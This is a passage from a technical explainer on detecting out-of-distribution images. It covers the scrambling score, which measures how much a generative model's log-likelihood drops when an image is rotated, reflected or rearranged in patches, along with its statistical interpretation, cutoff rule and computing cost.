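# Detecting outlier images by scrambling them and measuring the change in a generative model's log-likelihood

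## Why an image model can rate outliers above inliers

Outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. An image from that distribution is an inlier, and an image from any other distribution is an outlier. Outlier detection is mostly used as a safeguard. An image classifier has to assign one of its labels to every image, and it often assigns a wrong one with high confidence when the image is unlike anything in its training set. Engineers want a separate check that stops such images before they reach the classifier.

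One way to detect an outlier image is to rotate it, mirror it, or cut it into pieces and rearrange them, then measure how far a generative model's log-likelihood falls. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) proposed two sets of such transformations and tested them on 32×32-pixel images, using image models that were standard at the time. Their method corrects a simpler detector, which uses only the log-likelihood of the original image and can rank outliers as more normal than inliers.

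Both detectors must work without class labels or sample outliers. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) define the task as deciding whether a test image came from the same distribution as a given set of unlabelled images. A detector that learns from sample outliers needs examples of every kind that might turn up, which is often impractical, as Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

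### Likelihood as an outlier score

A generative model assigns to every possible image $x$ a probability, or a probability density if it treats pixel values as continuous. The logarithm of that number is the image's log-likelihood, $\log p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images. This amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model,

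$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p^*(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The simple detector flags any image whose log-likelihood is below a threshold. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal score if the outliers follow a uniform distribution. But images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel arrays look something like television static, while the outliers that matter in practice are mostly photographs of other subjects.

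A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so its log-likelihood is a sum of thousands of small contributions. Most papers divide the negative log-likelihood by 3,072 and report bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)/3072$, which is lower for more likely images.

Three kinds of generative model recur in this literature. An autoregressive model goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of the predictions,

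$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term for each predicted value. PixelCNN++, which Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name, is a model of this kind. It predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left.

A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $g$ to turn an image into an array of noise, $z=g(x)$, and computes

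$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the log-density of the noise, usually under a standard Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The result is an exact density. Kingma and Dhariwal's *Glow* (2018) builds $g$ from layers that are easy to invert and whose determinants are quick to compute. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows faded around 2021 or 2022 as diffusion and transformer models took over, and a team at Apple revived it in 2025.

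*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the image from them. A VAE gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This bound is a term for how well the decoder reconstructs the image, minus a KL divergence that keeps the code close to a fixed Gaussian.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen outlier ranks as more outlying than a randomly chosen inlier. Suppose three inliers have log-likelihoods of −90, −100 and −120, and two outliers have −80 and −95. The detector ranks a pair correctly when the outlier has the lower log-likelihood. This happens in only one of the six pairs, −95 against −90, so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17. A perfect detector gets 1,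 and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, the detector more often ranks the inlier as more outlying than the outlier.

### The reversed ranking

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it rated the house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 pictures, even those in its own training set. When trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, Glow also rated outliers as more likely, in this case the handwritten digits of MNIST. A PixelCNN and a VAE behaved like Glow. Zhang and colleagues later measured similar gaps with their own PixelCNN.

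| Model | Training images | Inliers, bits per dimension | Outliers, bits per dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) | Nalisnick and colleagues |
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) | Nalisnick and colleagues |
| PixelCNN | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 2.13 (SVHN) | Zhang and colleagues |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 1.50 (MNIST) | Zhang and colleagues |

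Glow's log-likelihood is higher for the house numbers than for the inliers by just over one bit per dimension, which adds up to about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions.

Plain likelihood is therefore much worse than guessing as a detector. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.113 for their PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which means the model assigns a higher likelihood to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 image in about nine out of ten random pairs. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, they report 0.074. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Voleti, Oberman and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.08 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and 0.05 to 0.07 for its own flows.

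Flagging the images with the highest likelihood instead would not help, because the reversal depends on which images are inliers and which are outliers. A Glow model trained on SVHN does not rate CIFAR-10 above SVHN. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and celebrity faces as the outliers, the PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.602, so likelihood separated the two weakly but in the expected direction. Among the images that Voleti and colleagues tried, those of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood and random pixels the lowest, so a reversed rule would miss the random pixels.

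Nor is poor training to blame. Nalisnick and colleagues followed the two curves through training and found no point at which they crossed, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. An identity that Kim and Yoon take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem makes this less surprising. For inliers from a distribution $P$ and outliers from $Q$,

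$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

where $H$ is entropy, roughly the amount of unpredictable variation in a distribution. A detector wants the left side to be positive. Perfect training brings $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)$ down to zero, but the left side is still negative if the entropy of the inliers exceeds that of the outliers by more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)$. Photographs of frogs and lorries vary in far more ways than house numbers on plain backgrounds do.

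Nalisnick and colleagues reached a related conclusion using an approximation for a simplified version of Glow. SVHN has about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In their formula, this alone gives SVHN the higher likelihood, whatever the model's weights. They call the approximation crude, but it correctly predicted that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the higher likelihoods to the low complexity of the images that receive them, which they estimate with compression software.

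A model can also assign high density to an image that it would never generate. The follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ away, because there is far more volume at that distance. Similarly, models trained on CIFAR-10 never generated images that looked like house numbers.

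Newer models still have this problem. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports the same preference for simple images in autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models. The preference also appears within a single dataset, where the CIFAR-10 test images with the highest density tend to have smooth backgrounds and little fine detail. Simpler images still received higher density when the training set was only the lowest-density image in CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong association between a generative model's quality and its ability to separate outliers from CIFAR-10.

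### Error and spread in PixelCNN++

These explanations concern whole distributions. PixelCNN++ allows a closer look, because its log-likelihood breaks up into separate predictions. For each colour value the model outputs a distribution over the 256 possible intensities, which it forms by mixing several bell-shaped logistic curves. Each curve has a location $\mu$, the best guess, and a scale $s$, the width of the spread around that guess. With a single curve, and leaving aside the extreme values 0 and 255, the probability of the actual value $x$ is

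$$P(x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{x+0.5-\mu}{s}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-0.5-\mu}{s}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This number is high when the guess is accurate and the spread is narrow, but a narrow spread lowers it when the guess is far off. If the guess is exactly right, the probability is about 0.12 with a narrow spread (a scale of 2) and 0.03 with a wide one (a scale of 8). If the guess is off by ten intensity levels, the probability is 0.003 with the narrow spread and 0.022 with the wide one.

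Umapathi and colleagues measured the error and spread of the pixel predictions made by a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. Both were smaller on images of house numbers, which were absent from the training set, than on CIFAR-10 test images.

The results differ slightly for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. The error was marginally higher on the digits, which should have lowered their likelihood, but the spread was so much narrower that they still scored higher. Umapathi and colleagues think the cause is the black background that fills most of an MNIST image. Another black pixel is a very safe prediction next to several black ones, even for a model that has learned nothing about clothes or digits.

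### Local and long-range dependencies

The black background is an extreme case of a local dependency, a statistical relation between a pixel and its close neighbours. In a photograph of a face, neighbouring pixels on the cheek have nearly the same colour, and the edge of a lip continues from one row of pixels to the next. A long-range dependency relates distant parts of the image. For example, the eyes lie above the mouth, and the left eye has the same colour as the right. Smooth patches and continuous edges occur in almost all pictures, so a model that learns them from one collection can use them on another, but learning the arrangement of eyes and mouth does not help it predict an image of a house number.

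Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the likelihood comes from neighbouring pixels alone by comparing a full PixelCNN with a restricted model in which each prediction depends only on pixels at most three rows above or three columns to the side. On CIFAR-10, the training distribution, the restricted model was 0.13 bits per dimension worse (3.25 against 3.12). On SVHN, both models scored 2.13. After training on Fashion-MNIST, the restricted model did slightly better than the full one on MNIST, at 1.49 against 1.50.

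Knowledge of the wider layout favoured the inliers by 0.13 bits per dimension. But the house numbers led by 0.99 bits, more than seven times as much, because of predictions that a purely local model makes just as well. Salimans and colleagues had earlier found the same weak link between layout and likelihood. PixelCNN++ variants with a small field of view reached 3.03 to 3.11 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.92 for the full model, even though the images they generated lacked any global structure.

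The likelihood does contain some information about layout, but neighbouring pixels contribute much more to it. If their contribution misleads the detector, a transformation that keeps neighbouring pixels together but breaks up the layout may reveal the layout's contribution. Umapathi and colleagues start with the simplest such transformation, turning the picture upside down. An inverted face still has smooth cheeks and unbroken edges, but the eyes are now below the nose and the nose is below the mouth. A PixelCNN++ trained on upright faces predicts pixels from the top down, so it has to predict each feature from an unfamiliar context, and its predictions should get worse. Turning a traffic sign upside down should make little difference, because the model wasn't trained on traffic signs in the first place.

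In a test with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, inverted faces had systematically lower log-likelihoods than upright ones, while inverted and upright German traffic signs had virtually identical values. The size of the drop, on which the scrambling score is based, therefore distinguished faces from signs. The drop measures layout alone only to the extent that the transformation preserves local structure, and inversion does not fully preserve it. For example, if a face is lit from above, a cheek that darkened towards the jaw darkens towards the top of the picture after inversion.

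## How the scrambling score is computed

The test with upside-down faces used a single transformation. Umapathi and colleagues extend it to a set $\mathcal{T}$ of several. For each transformation $T$, they subtract the log-likelihood of the transformed copy $Tx$ from that of the original image $x$, and they add up the differences to get the scrambling score:

$$S(x)=\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_\theta(Tx)\big].$$

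High values indicate an inlier, although Umapathi and colleagues call the quantity an "outlier detection score". In one sentence of their paper, they also describe subtracting the original's log-likelihood from the inverted image's, which is the reverse of the formula above. Only the formula fits their prediction that inliers will score higher than outliers. Implementing the sentence instead would reverse every ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05.

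### The procedure

The detector needs a trained generative model, a set of transformations and two fixed numbers. The first number is a cutoff on the plain log-likelihood, which comes from the training images. The second is a threshold on the scrambling score. For each new image $x$, the steps are:

1. Compute $\log p_\theta(x)$.
2. If it is below the cutoff, label the image an outlier and stop.
3. Otherwise, make a copy $Tx$ with each transformation in the set and compute $\log p_\theta(Tx)$ for each copy.
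4. Subtract each copy's log-likelihood from $\log p_\theta(x)$ and add up the differences.
5. Label the image an outlier if the sum is below the threshold, and an inlier if it is not.

As an example, take a model trained on CIFAR-10 and a set of seven transformations. Suppose a photograph of a frog has a log-likelihood of −6,640 and its seven copies average −6,725. The average drop is 85, so the score is 7 × 85 = 595. A house number has a log-likelihood of −4,540, and its copies average −4,550, which gives a score of 70. Plain likelihood ranks the house number as the more normal of the two by a wide margin, while the scrambling score puts the frog first. (The drops are invented, but the two starting values are about what the PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues gave for typical images of each kind, converted from bits per dimension to natural logarithms.)

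Umapathi and colleagues did not need a threshold for the score, because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, but anyone who uses the detector does. A simple way to set one without sample outliers is to score some inliers that were not used for training and take, say, the fifth percentile of their scores. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about one inlier in twenty, plus any that the cutoff rejects.

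Dividing the sum by the number of transformations would give the average drop and leave the ranking of the images unchanged. Without that division, a threshold chosen for seven transformations does not carry over to nine.

### Stirring

The first set, stirring, consists of seven rotations and reflections. In the table below, A, B, C and D are the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right quarters of the original image, which is written AB / CD. The last column gives the new position of the pixel that was in row $r$ and column $c$ of a 32×32 image, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 31.

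| Transformation | Quarters afterwards | New row and column |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° clockwise | CA / DB | $c,\ 31-r$ |
| Rotation by 180° | DC / BA | $31-r,\ 31-c$ |
| Rotation by 270° clockwise | BD / AC | $31-c,\ r$ |
| Mirror reflection (left to right) | BA / DC | $r,\ 31-c$ |
| Reflection, then 90° clockwise | DB / CA | $31-c,\ 31-r$ |
| Reflection, then 180° | CD / AB | $31-r,\ c$ |
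| Reflection, then 270° clockwise | AC / BD | $c,\ r$ |

Rotating or flipping the whole image also rotates or flips the contents of each quarter. Two of the transformations leave a pair of quarters in place but reflect their contents.

These seven transformations are all the symmetries of a square except the one that leaves the image unchanged, so no other combination of quarter turns and reflections would give a new result. Two of them turn a face upside down, one by rotating it 180° and the other by flipping it top to bottom. Using all seven guards against cases where one transformation barely changes the image, such as an 8, which still looks like an 8 upside down.

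### Shaking

The second set, shaking, cuts the image into pieces and moves them without turning them. Umapathi and colleagues cut the image into top and bottom halves, into left and right halves, or into quarters. They keep only the derangements, the arrangements in which no piece stays in its original place.

Two halves have one derangement, which is to swap them. Four quarters can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, and the number of derangements among these follows from inclusion and exclusion:

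$$24-4\cdot 6+6\cdot 2-4\cdot 1+1=9.$$

There are four choices of a quarter to hold in place, and each leaves 3! = 6 arrangements of the others, which gives the 24 to subtract. This subtracts an arrangement with two quarters in place twice, so the next term adds such cases back, and the last two terms make the same kind of adjustment for three and four quarters. In the notation of the table above, the nine derangements are:

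- BA / DC, which is the same as swapping the left and right halves
- CD / AB, which is the same as swapping the top and bottom halves
- DC / BA, which swaps the quarters along both diagonals
- BC / DA, BD / AC, CA / DB, CD / BA, DA / BC and DC / AB, in which all four quarters move round in a cycle

The three ways of cutting therefore produce 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 rearrangements. The two from cutting into halves duplicate two of the nine from cutting into quarters, so shaking is the set of all nine derangements of four quarters. Some of the letter patterns also appear in the stirring table, but the images are different because shaking keeps each quarter upright.

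The score uses all nine derangements of the patches, so it is always the same for a given image and model, although Umapathi and colleagues describe the shuffling as random. Cutting the image into sixteen patches would require random sampling, since sixteen patches have more than seven trillion derangements.

Shaking leaves most neighbouring pixels together. A 32×32 image has 1,984 pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and only 64 of them cross a midline. Even if a derangement separates all 64, about 97% of the pairs remain intact. Swapping two halves separates only 32 pairs. Stirring separates none, but it changes the direction in which the neighbours lie.

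### Why the transformations must be bijective

All sixteen transformations are bijective, meaning that each can be undone. They only move pixels around, keeping each pixel's three colour values together. The scrambled copy therefore contains the same 3,072 numbers as the original, with the same average colour and variance. If a model assigns an image a higher likelihood only because of these statistics, it does the same for the copy, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the effect.

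A transformation that discards information does not have this property. Blurring, for example, makes an image easier to predict by smoothing away fine detail, and it removes more from a detailed image than from a plain one. The difference in log-likelihood would then depend heavily on how detailed the original was. If a transformation turned every image into the same grey square, the score would subtract the same constant from every log-likelihood and rank the images exactly as plain likelihood does. Rotating by an angle such as 45° is also unsuitable, because it cuts off the corners, leaves gaps to fill and blends neighbouring pixels.

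A bijective $T$ also ensures that the probabilities $p_\theta(Tx)$ still add up to one over all possible images $x$, so each term of the score is the log-ratio of two proper probability distributions. For models that give a density, such as Glow, a general invertible transformation would require a correction for stretching or squeezing the space of images. Moving pixels around does neither, so the correction is zero.

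A bijective scrambling can still destroy the local dependencies that the two images are supposed to share, as happens when all 1,024 pixels are shuffled at random.

The method needs no retraining because both log-likelihoods come from the same model with the same weights. Umapathi and colleagues transform only the images they are testing, so the method also works on a model that someone else has trained. They contrast it with GOAD, an earlier detector by Bergman and Hoshen that must also apply its random affine transformations during training. A pre-trained model can still be a poor fit if its developers added mirrored or rotated copies to the training set, a common practice when data is limited. The model should then predict such versions about as well as the originals, and the corresponding terms of the score would shrink towards zero.

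The reconstruction term in a VAE's likelihood estimate has its own bias, which scrambling does not remove. Umapathi and colleagues therefore stretched the contrast of the images and corrected the reconstruction term before computing the score for VAEs.

### The lower-tail cutoff

Random noise is a problem for the scrambling score because some noise images can get a high score by chance. An image of noise has no layout to disturb, so on average its log-likelihood should not change when its pixels move. But the log-likelihoods are very large negative numbers, and those of a single image and its scrambled copy can still differ by a large amount. With a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, Umapathi and colleagues found that the stirring score varied much more among noise images than among pictures of clothing.

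Plain likelihood is enough to detect such images, because their likelihoods are far lower than those of any training image. Umapathi and colleagues therefore add a rule called the conditional correction, which is the lower-tail cutoff of step 2. They compute the log-likelihoods of the training images and immediately label a test image an outlier if its log-likelihood is more than three median absolute deviations below their median. The rule has no upper limit, so images of house numbers to which a CIFAR-10 model assigns unusually high likelihood pass this test, and the scrambling score has to detect them.

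The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the values from their own median. Take five log-likelihoods of −6,900, −6,700, −6,640, −6,500 and −3,000. The median is −6,640, and the distances from it are 260, 60, 0, 140 and 3,640, so the MAD is 140 and the cutoff, three MADs below the median, is −6,640 − 3 × 140 = −7,060. The extreme value of −3,000 has little influence on the MAD but far more on the standard deviation, which is about 1,480 for the same numbers. A cutoff three standard deviations below the mean would be about −10,390. For this reason, Leys, Ley and Klein (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, recommend the MAD over the more common rule based on the mean and standard deviation. Umapathi and colleagues cite that paper for their cutoff.

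"Three MADs" can mean two different distances, depending on whether the MAD is scaled. In a Gaussian distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the unscaled MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Statisticians often multiply it by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) to match the standard deviation. Lin's *outliers mad*, a manual page for an R function, gives 1.4826 as the usual constant. The Python library SciPy's older MAD function applied this factor by default, but its replacement applies it only if the user asks for it.

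| Convention | Cutoff below the median | Gaussian inliers rejected | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled MAD | 2.02 standard deviations | about 2.2% | about 215 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 3 standard deviations | about 0.13% | about 13 |

The unscaled rule rejects about sixteen times as many inliers. Umapathi and colleagues describe the criterion as three times the MAD and give no scale factor, so anyone reproducing their results should take it from their released code. The true share of inliers rejected will also differ from both figures if the log-likelihoods are not Gaussian. It may be higher for new inliers than for the training images, which a model usually fits slightly better.

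For Glow, the training log-likelihoods were clearly not Gaussian, and Umapathi and colleagues set the cutoff at the 99.5th percentile of the training data instead. This must refer to the negative log-likelihood, because a cutoff at the 99.5th percentile of the log-likelihood would reject nearly every image. This cutoff therefore rejects 0.5% of the training images, whatever the shape of their distribution.

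All of the main results that Umapathi and colleagues report for stirring and shaking include the cutoff, so each of them measures two tests in combination. Suppose the cutoff rejects a share $a$ of the inliers and a share $b$ of the outliers, and the scrambling score has an AUROC of $A$ on the images that pass. If all rejected images tie for the most outlying place in the ranking, and a tie counts as half, the combined result is

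$$\mathrm{AUROC}=(1-a)\big[b+(1-b)A\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}ab.$$

When the outliers are noise and the cutoff catches all of them, $b=1$ and the combined AUROC is $1-a/2$, or about 0.99 with the unscaled rule. This doesn't depend on $A$, so it would be the same even if the scrambling score were no better than guessing. House numbers tested on a CIFAR-10 model mostly have higher log-likelihoods than the inliers, so $b$ should be close to zero and the combined AUROC close to $(1-a)A$. A high AUROC on house numbers is therefore evidence that scrambling works, unlike a high AUROC on noise. Umapathi and colleagues give results without the cutoff in an appendix.

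### Computing cost

Stirring takes eight evaluations of the model, one for the original image and one for each of the seven copies. Shaking takes ten. The original needs only one evaluation because its log-likelihood is the same in every term of the sum. If the cutoff rejects an image, its copies don't need to be evaluated.

PixelCNN++ can evaluate the log-likelihood of an existing image quickly. All the pixels are already known, so the model can compute all its predictions in a single pass. Generating a new image is slow because the model has to produce the pixels one after another.

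Umapathi and colleagues measured average time per image and peak memory use across their colour datasets. They compared their method with Serrà and colleagues' compression-based score and Ren and colleagues' likelihood-ratio method, which compares the main model with a second one trained on noisy images. They ran their experiments on machines with two Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, a consumer model from 2017.

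| Method | Model evaluations | Time per image (ms) | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring | 8 | 14.07 | 3,143 |
| Shaking | 10 | 18.02 | 3,289 |
| Compression-based score | 1, plus compression | 4.69 | 3,121 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2, from two models | 7.95, plus training the second model | 3,634 |

Stirring took three times as long as the compression-based score, and shaking nearly four times as long. At these speeds, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take about 47 seconds with the compression-based score, 2 minutes 21 seconds with stirring and 3 minutes with shaking. Running time increased less than the number of evaluations did, probably because a graphics card can process several copies of an image together. Stirring used less than 1% more memory than the compression-based score, and shaking about 5% more.

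The likelihood ratio was faster than either form of scrambling once both of its models were ready, but its second model has to be trained for each new set of inliers. Scrambling avoids this training and only needs to compute the log-likelihoods of the training images once, to set the cutoff. However, it requires extra computation for every image it checks, which takes longer with a larger or slower generative model.

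## What the change in log-likelihood measures

Umapathi and colleagues designed the scrambling score to isolate the part of the log-likelihood that depends on an image's layout. They also interpret the score as a log-likelihood ratio between the original image and its perturbed copy, assuming that local and long-range dependencies contribute separate factors to the likelihood. The score is a likelihood ratio even without that assumption, and elementary probability is enough to identify the two distributions it compares.

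### A ratio between inliers and scrambled inliers

Write $p$ for the model's distribution $p_\theta$, and take a single transformation $T$. Because $T$ only moves pixels around, the function that assigns to each image $x$ the value $p(Tx)$, written $p\circ T$, is itself a probability distribution. If $X$ has density $p$, then the scrambled image $Y=T^{-1}X$ has density

$$p_Y(y)=p(Ty)\,|\det T|=p(Ty).$$

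The determinant drops out because its absolute value is always 1 for a permutation of the inputs, as *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) points out.

So $p\circ T$ is the distribution of inliers (images that the model would generate) scrambled by the inverse of $T$. If $T$ turns an image 90° clockwise, $p\circ T$ is the distribution of inliers turned 90° anticlockwise, since $T$ turns those upright again. The distinction between $T$ and its inverse doesn't matter for the full score, because stirring and shaking each include the inverse of every transformation they contain.

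Each term of the score can now be written as

$$\log p(x)-\log p(Tx)=\log\frac{p(x)}{(p\circ T)(x)}.$$

The change in log-likelihood is the exact log-likelihood ratio between the hypothesis that $x$ is an inlier and the hypothesis that it is a scrambled inlier. A difference of 3 means the image is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the likelihood ratio has the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Järve and colleagues add that the ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC. If a model of faces were exact, no score could separate upright faces from upside-down ones better than the fall in log-likelihood when the picture is turned upside down.

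The lemma gives no such guarantee for house numbers or traffic signs, because the best test depends on what the outliers are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is an outlier are proportional to $p(x\mid\text{outlier})/p(x)$, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* stresses that $p(x)$ alone does not determine this ratio. In its example, inliers and outliers come from Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. An exact model of the inliers ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The likelihood ratio ranks them by how far right they are, which gives 0.92. A model with its mean far to the left would produce the same ranking as the ratio, although it would describe the inliers very poorly.

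A likelihood-based score therefore involves a guess about the outliers, even if the guess is unstated. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe Christopher Bishop's interpretation of plain likelihood as a ratio with a uniform distribution in the denominator. Images drawn from that distribution look like television static. The scrambling score replaces the uniform distribution with a distribution of scrambled inliers, which have the same colours as inliers and nearly the same textures, so only their arrangement distinguishes them.

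Scrambled inliers may approximate real outliers better than static does, but a real outlier, such as a picture of a house number, still differs from a scrambled photograph of a frog. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a likelihood ratio is optimal when its alternative is correctly specified, but that it gives up detection power against some other alternative. Experiments are needed to determine how well scrambled inliers represent real outliers.

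### The average score

The average score of a whole collection of images has a simple form. Let $q$ be the distribution of the test images, whatever they are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard decomposition,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q),$$

and subtract the same expression for a reference model $r$. The entropy $H(q)$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves $\mathrm{KL}(q\|r)-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. They used this to explain the success of earlier detectors whose reference was a second trained model or an image compressor. But $p\circ T$ is a distribution too, so it can serve as the reference, and substituting it gives

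$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x)-\log p(Tx)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p\circ T)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

For stirring or shaking, add this up over all the transformations in the set.

The missing entropy term can reverse the ranking under plain likelihood. Kim and Yoon trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and raised the entropy of the outliers, which were images of house numbers, by adding Gaussian noise to them alone. Plain likelihood performed very poorly when the noise was slight, but its AUROC quickly approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01. The experiment doesn't isolate entropy perfectly, because noise also moves the images away from what the model has learned. It also requires knowing which images are outliers. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a scrambled copy removes the entropy term without that knowledge.

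Applying $T$ to every image in two collections only relabels the images, so the KL divergence between the collections stays the same. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p\circ T)$ therefore equals $\mathrm{KL}(q_T\|p)$, where $q_T$ is the distribution of the scrambled test images. The average difference is thus how much scrambling increases the test images' KL divergence from the model. The table applies the formula to four kinds of test image.

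| Test images | Average difference for one $T$ | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers, exact model | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p\circ T)$ | never negative |
| Inliers from $p^*$, imperfect model | $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p\circ T)-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p)$ | positive if the model fits inliers better than scrambled inliers |
| Images whose distribution $T$ leaves unchanged | 0 | zero |
| Inliers scrambled by $T^{-1}$, exact model | $-\mathrm{KL}(p\circ T\,\|\,p)$ | never positive |

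With an exact model, the average change in log-likelihood for inliers is zero only if scrambling leaves their distribution unchanged. Rotation would leave the distribution of aerial photographs of gravel unchanged, because they have no right way up, so it would be useless for detecting outliers in that case.

If $T$ leaves the outliers' distribution unchanged, then $x$ and $Tx$ have the same distribution, so the average change in $\log p$ is zero for any model. The model may assign these outliers much higher likelihoods than the inliers, but their scrambled copies get equally high likelihoods on average. This argument doesn't cover outliers with a preferred orientation, whose average change can have either sign.

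Both divergences have to be finite. If a perfect model assigned zero probability to every house number, plain likelihood would detect all of them, but the scrambling score would be undefined because it would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think a perfect model would behave roughly this way, and they attribute the high likelihoods of outliers to errors in the trained models. The problem doesn't arise with PixelCNN++, because its logistic curves give every possible pixel value some probability.

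Averages alone don't determine how often the detector ranks a pair of images correctly. For plain likelihood, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem close this gap with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean. They use it to show when the reversed ranking must affect most pairs of images as well as the averages. The same inequality applies to the scrambling score. If the mean score of the inliers exceeds that of the outliers by $\mu>0$, and the variances of the two groups add up to $\sigma^2$, then

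$$\mathrm{AUROC}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

For example, with a gap of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 in each group, the AUROC must be at least 0.92. If both standard deviations were 400, the bound would be negative and therefore useless. So a mean score of zero for the outliers helps only if their individual scores also stay close to zero, and the scores of noise images do not.

### What cancels

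For a single image, the score removes every part of the log-likelihood that is the same for $x$ and $Tx$. Suppose that

$$\log p(x)=c(x)+r(x),\qquad c(Tx)=c(x).$$

Then the difference in log-likelihood is $r(x)-r(Tx)$, however large $c$ is. The term $c$ includes anything that depends only on which colours occur in the image, and not on where they occur. An image of one uniform colour is identical to its scrambled copy, so its score is exactly zero even if its likelihood is high.

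Umapathi and colleagues assume separate factors, with all local dependencies in $c$ and all long-range ones in $r$. This is only an approximation for real models. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from near and distant pixels together, and cutting an image creates new edges where the pieces meet. The likelihood-ratio interpretation is exact regardless, but the ratio measures long-range structure only as far as the approximation holds. Even then, the score is the long-range part for the image minus the long-range part for its scrambled copy. It equals the original's long-range part, up to a constant, only if the model assigns equally low probability to the layout of every scrambled copy.

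In a small example, the two parts are fully separate. Each image has a left patch and a right patch, each of type A or type B. Among inliers, A on the left with B on the right (AB) has probability 0.7, and BA, AA and BB each have probability 0.1. Given the types, the model predicts the texture inside each patch without regard to the patch's position. The texture lowers the log-likelihood by a fixed amount, which swapping the patches doesn't change. Log-likelihoods are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

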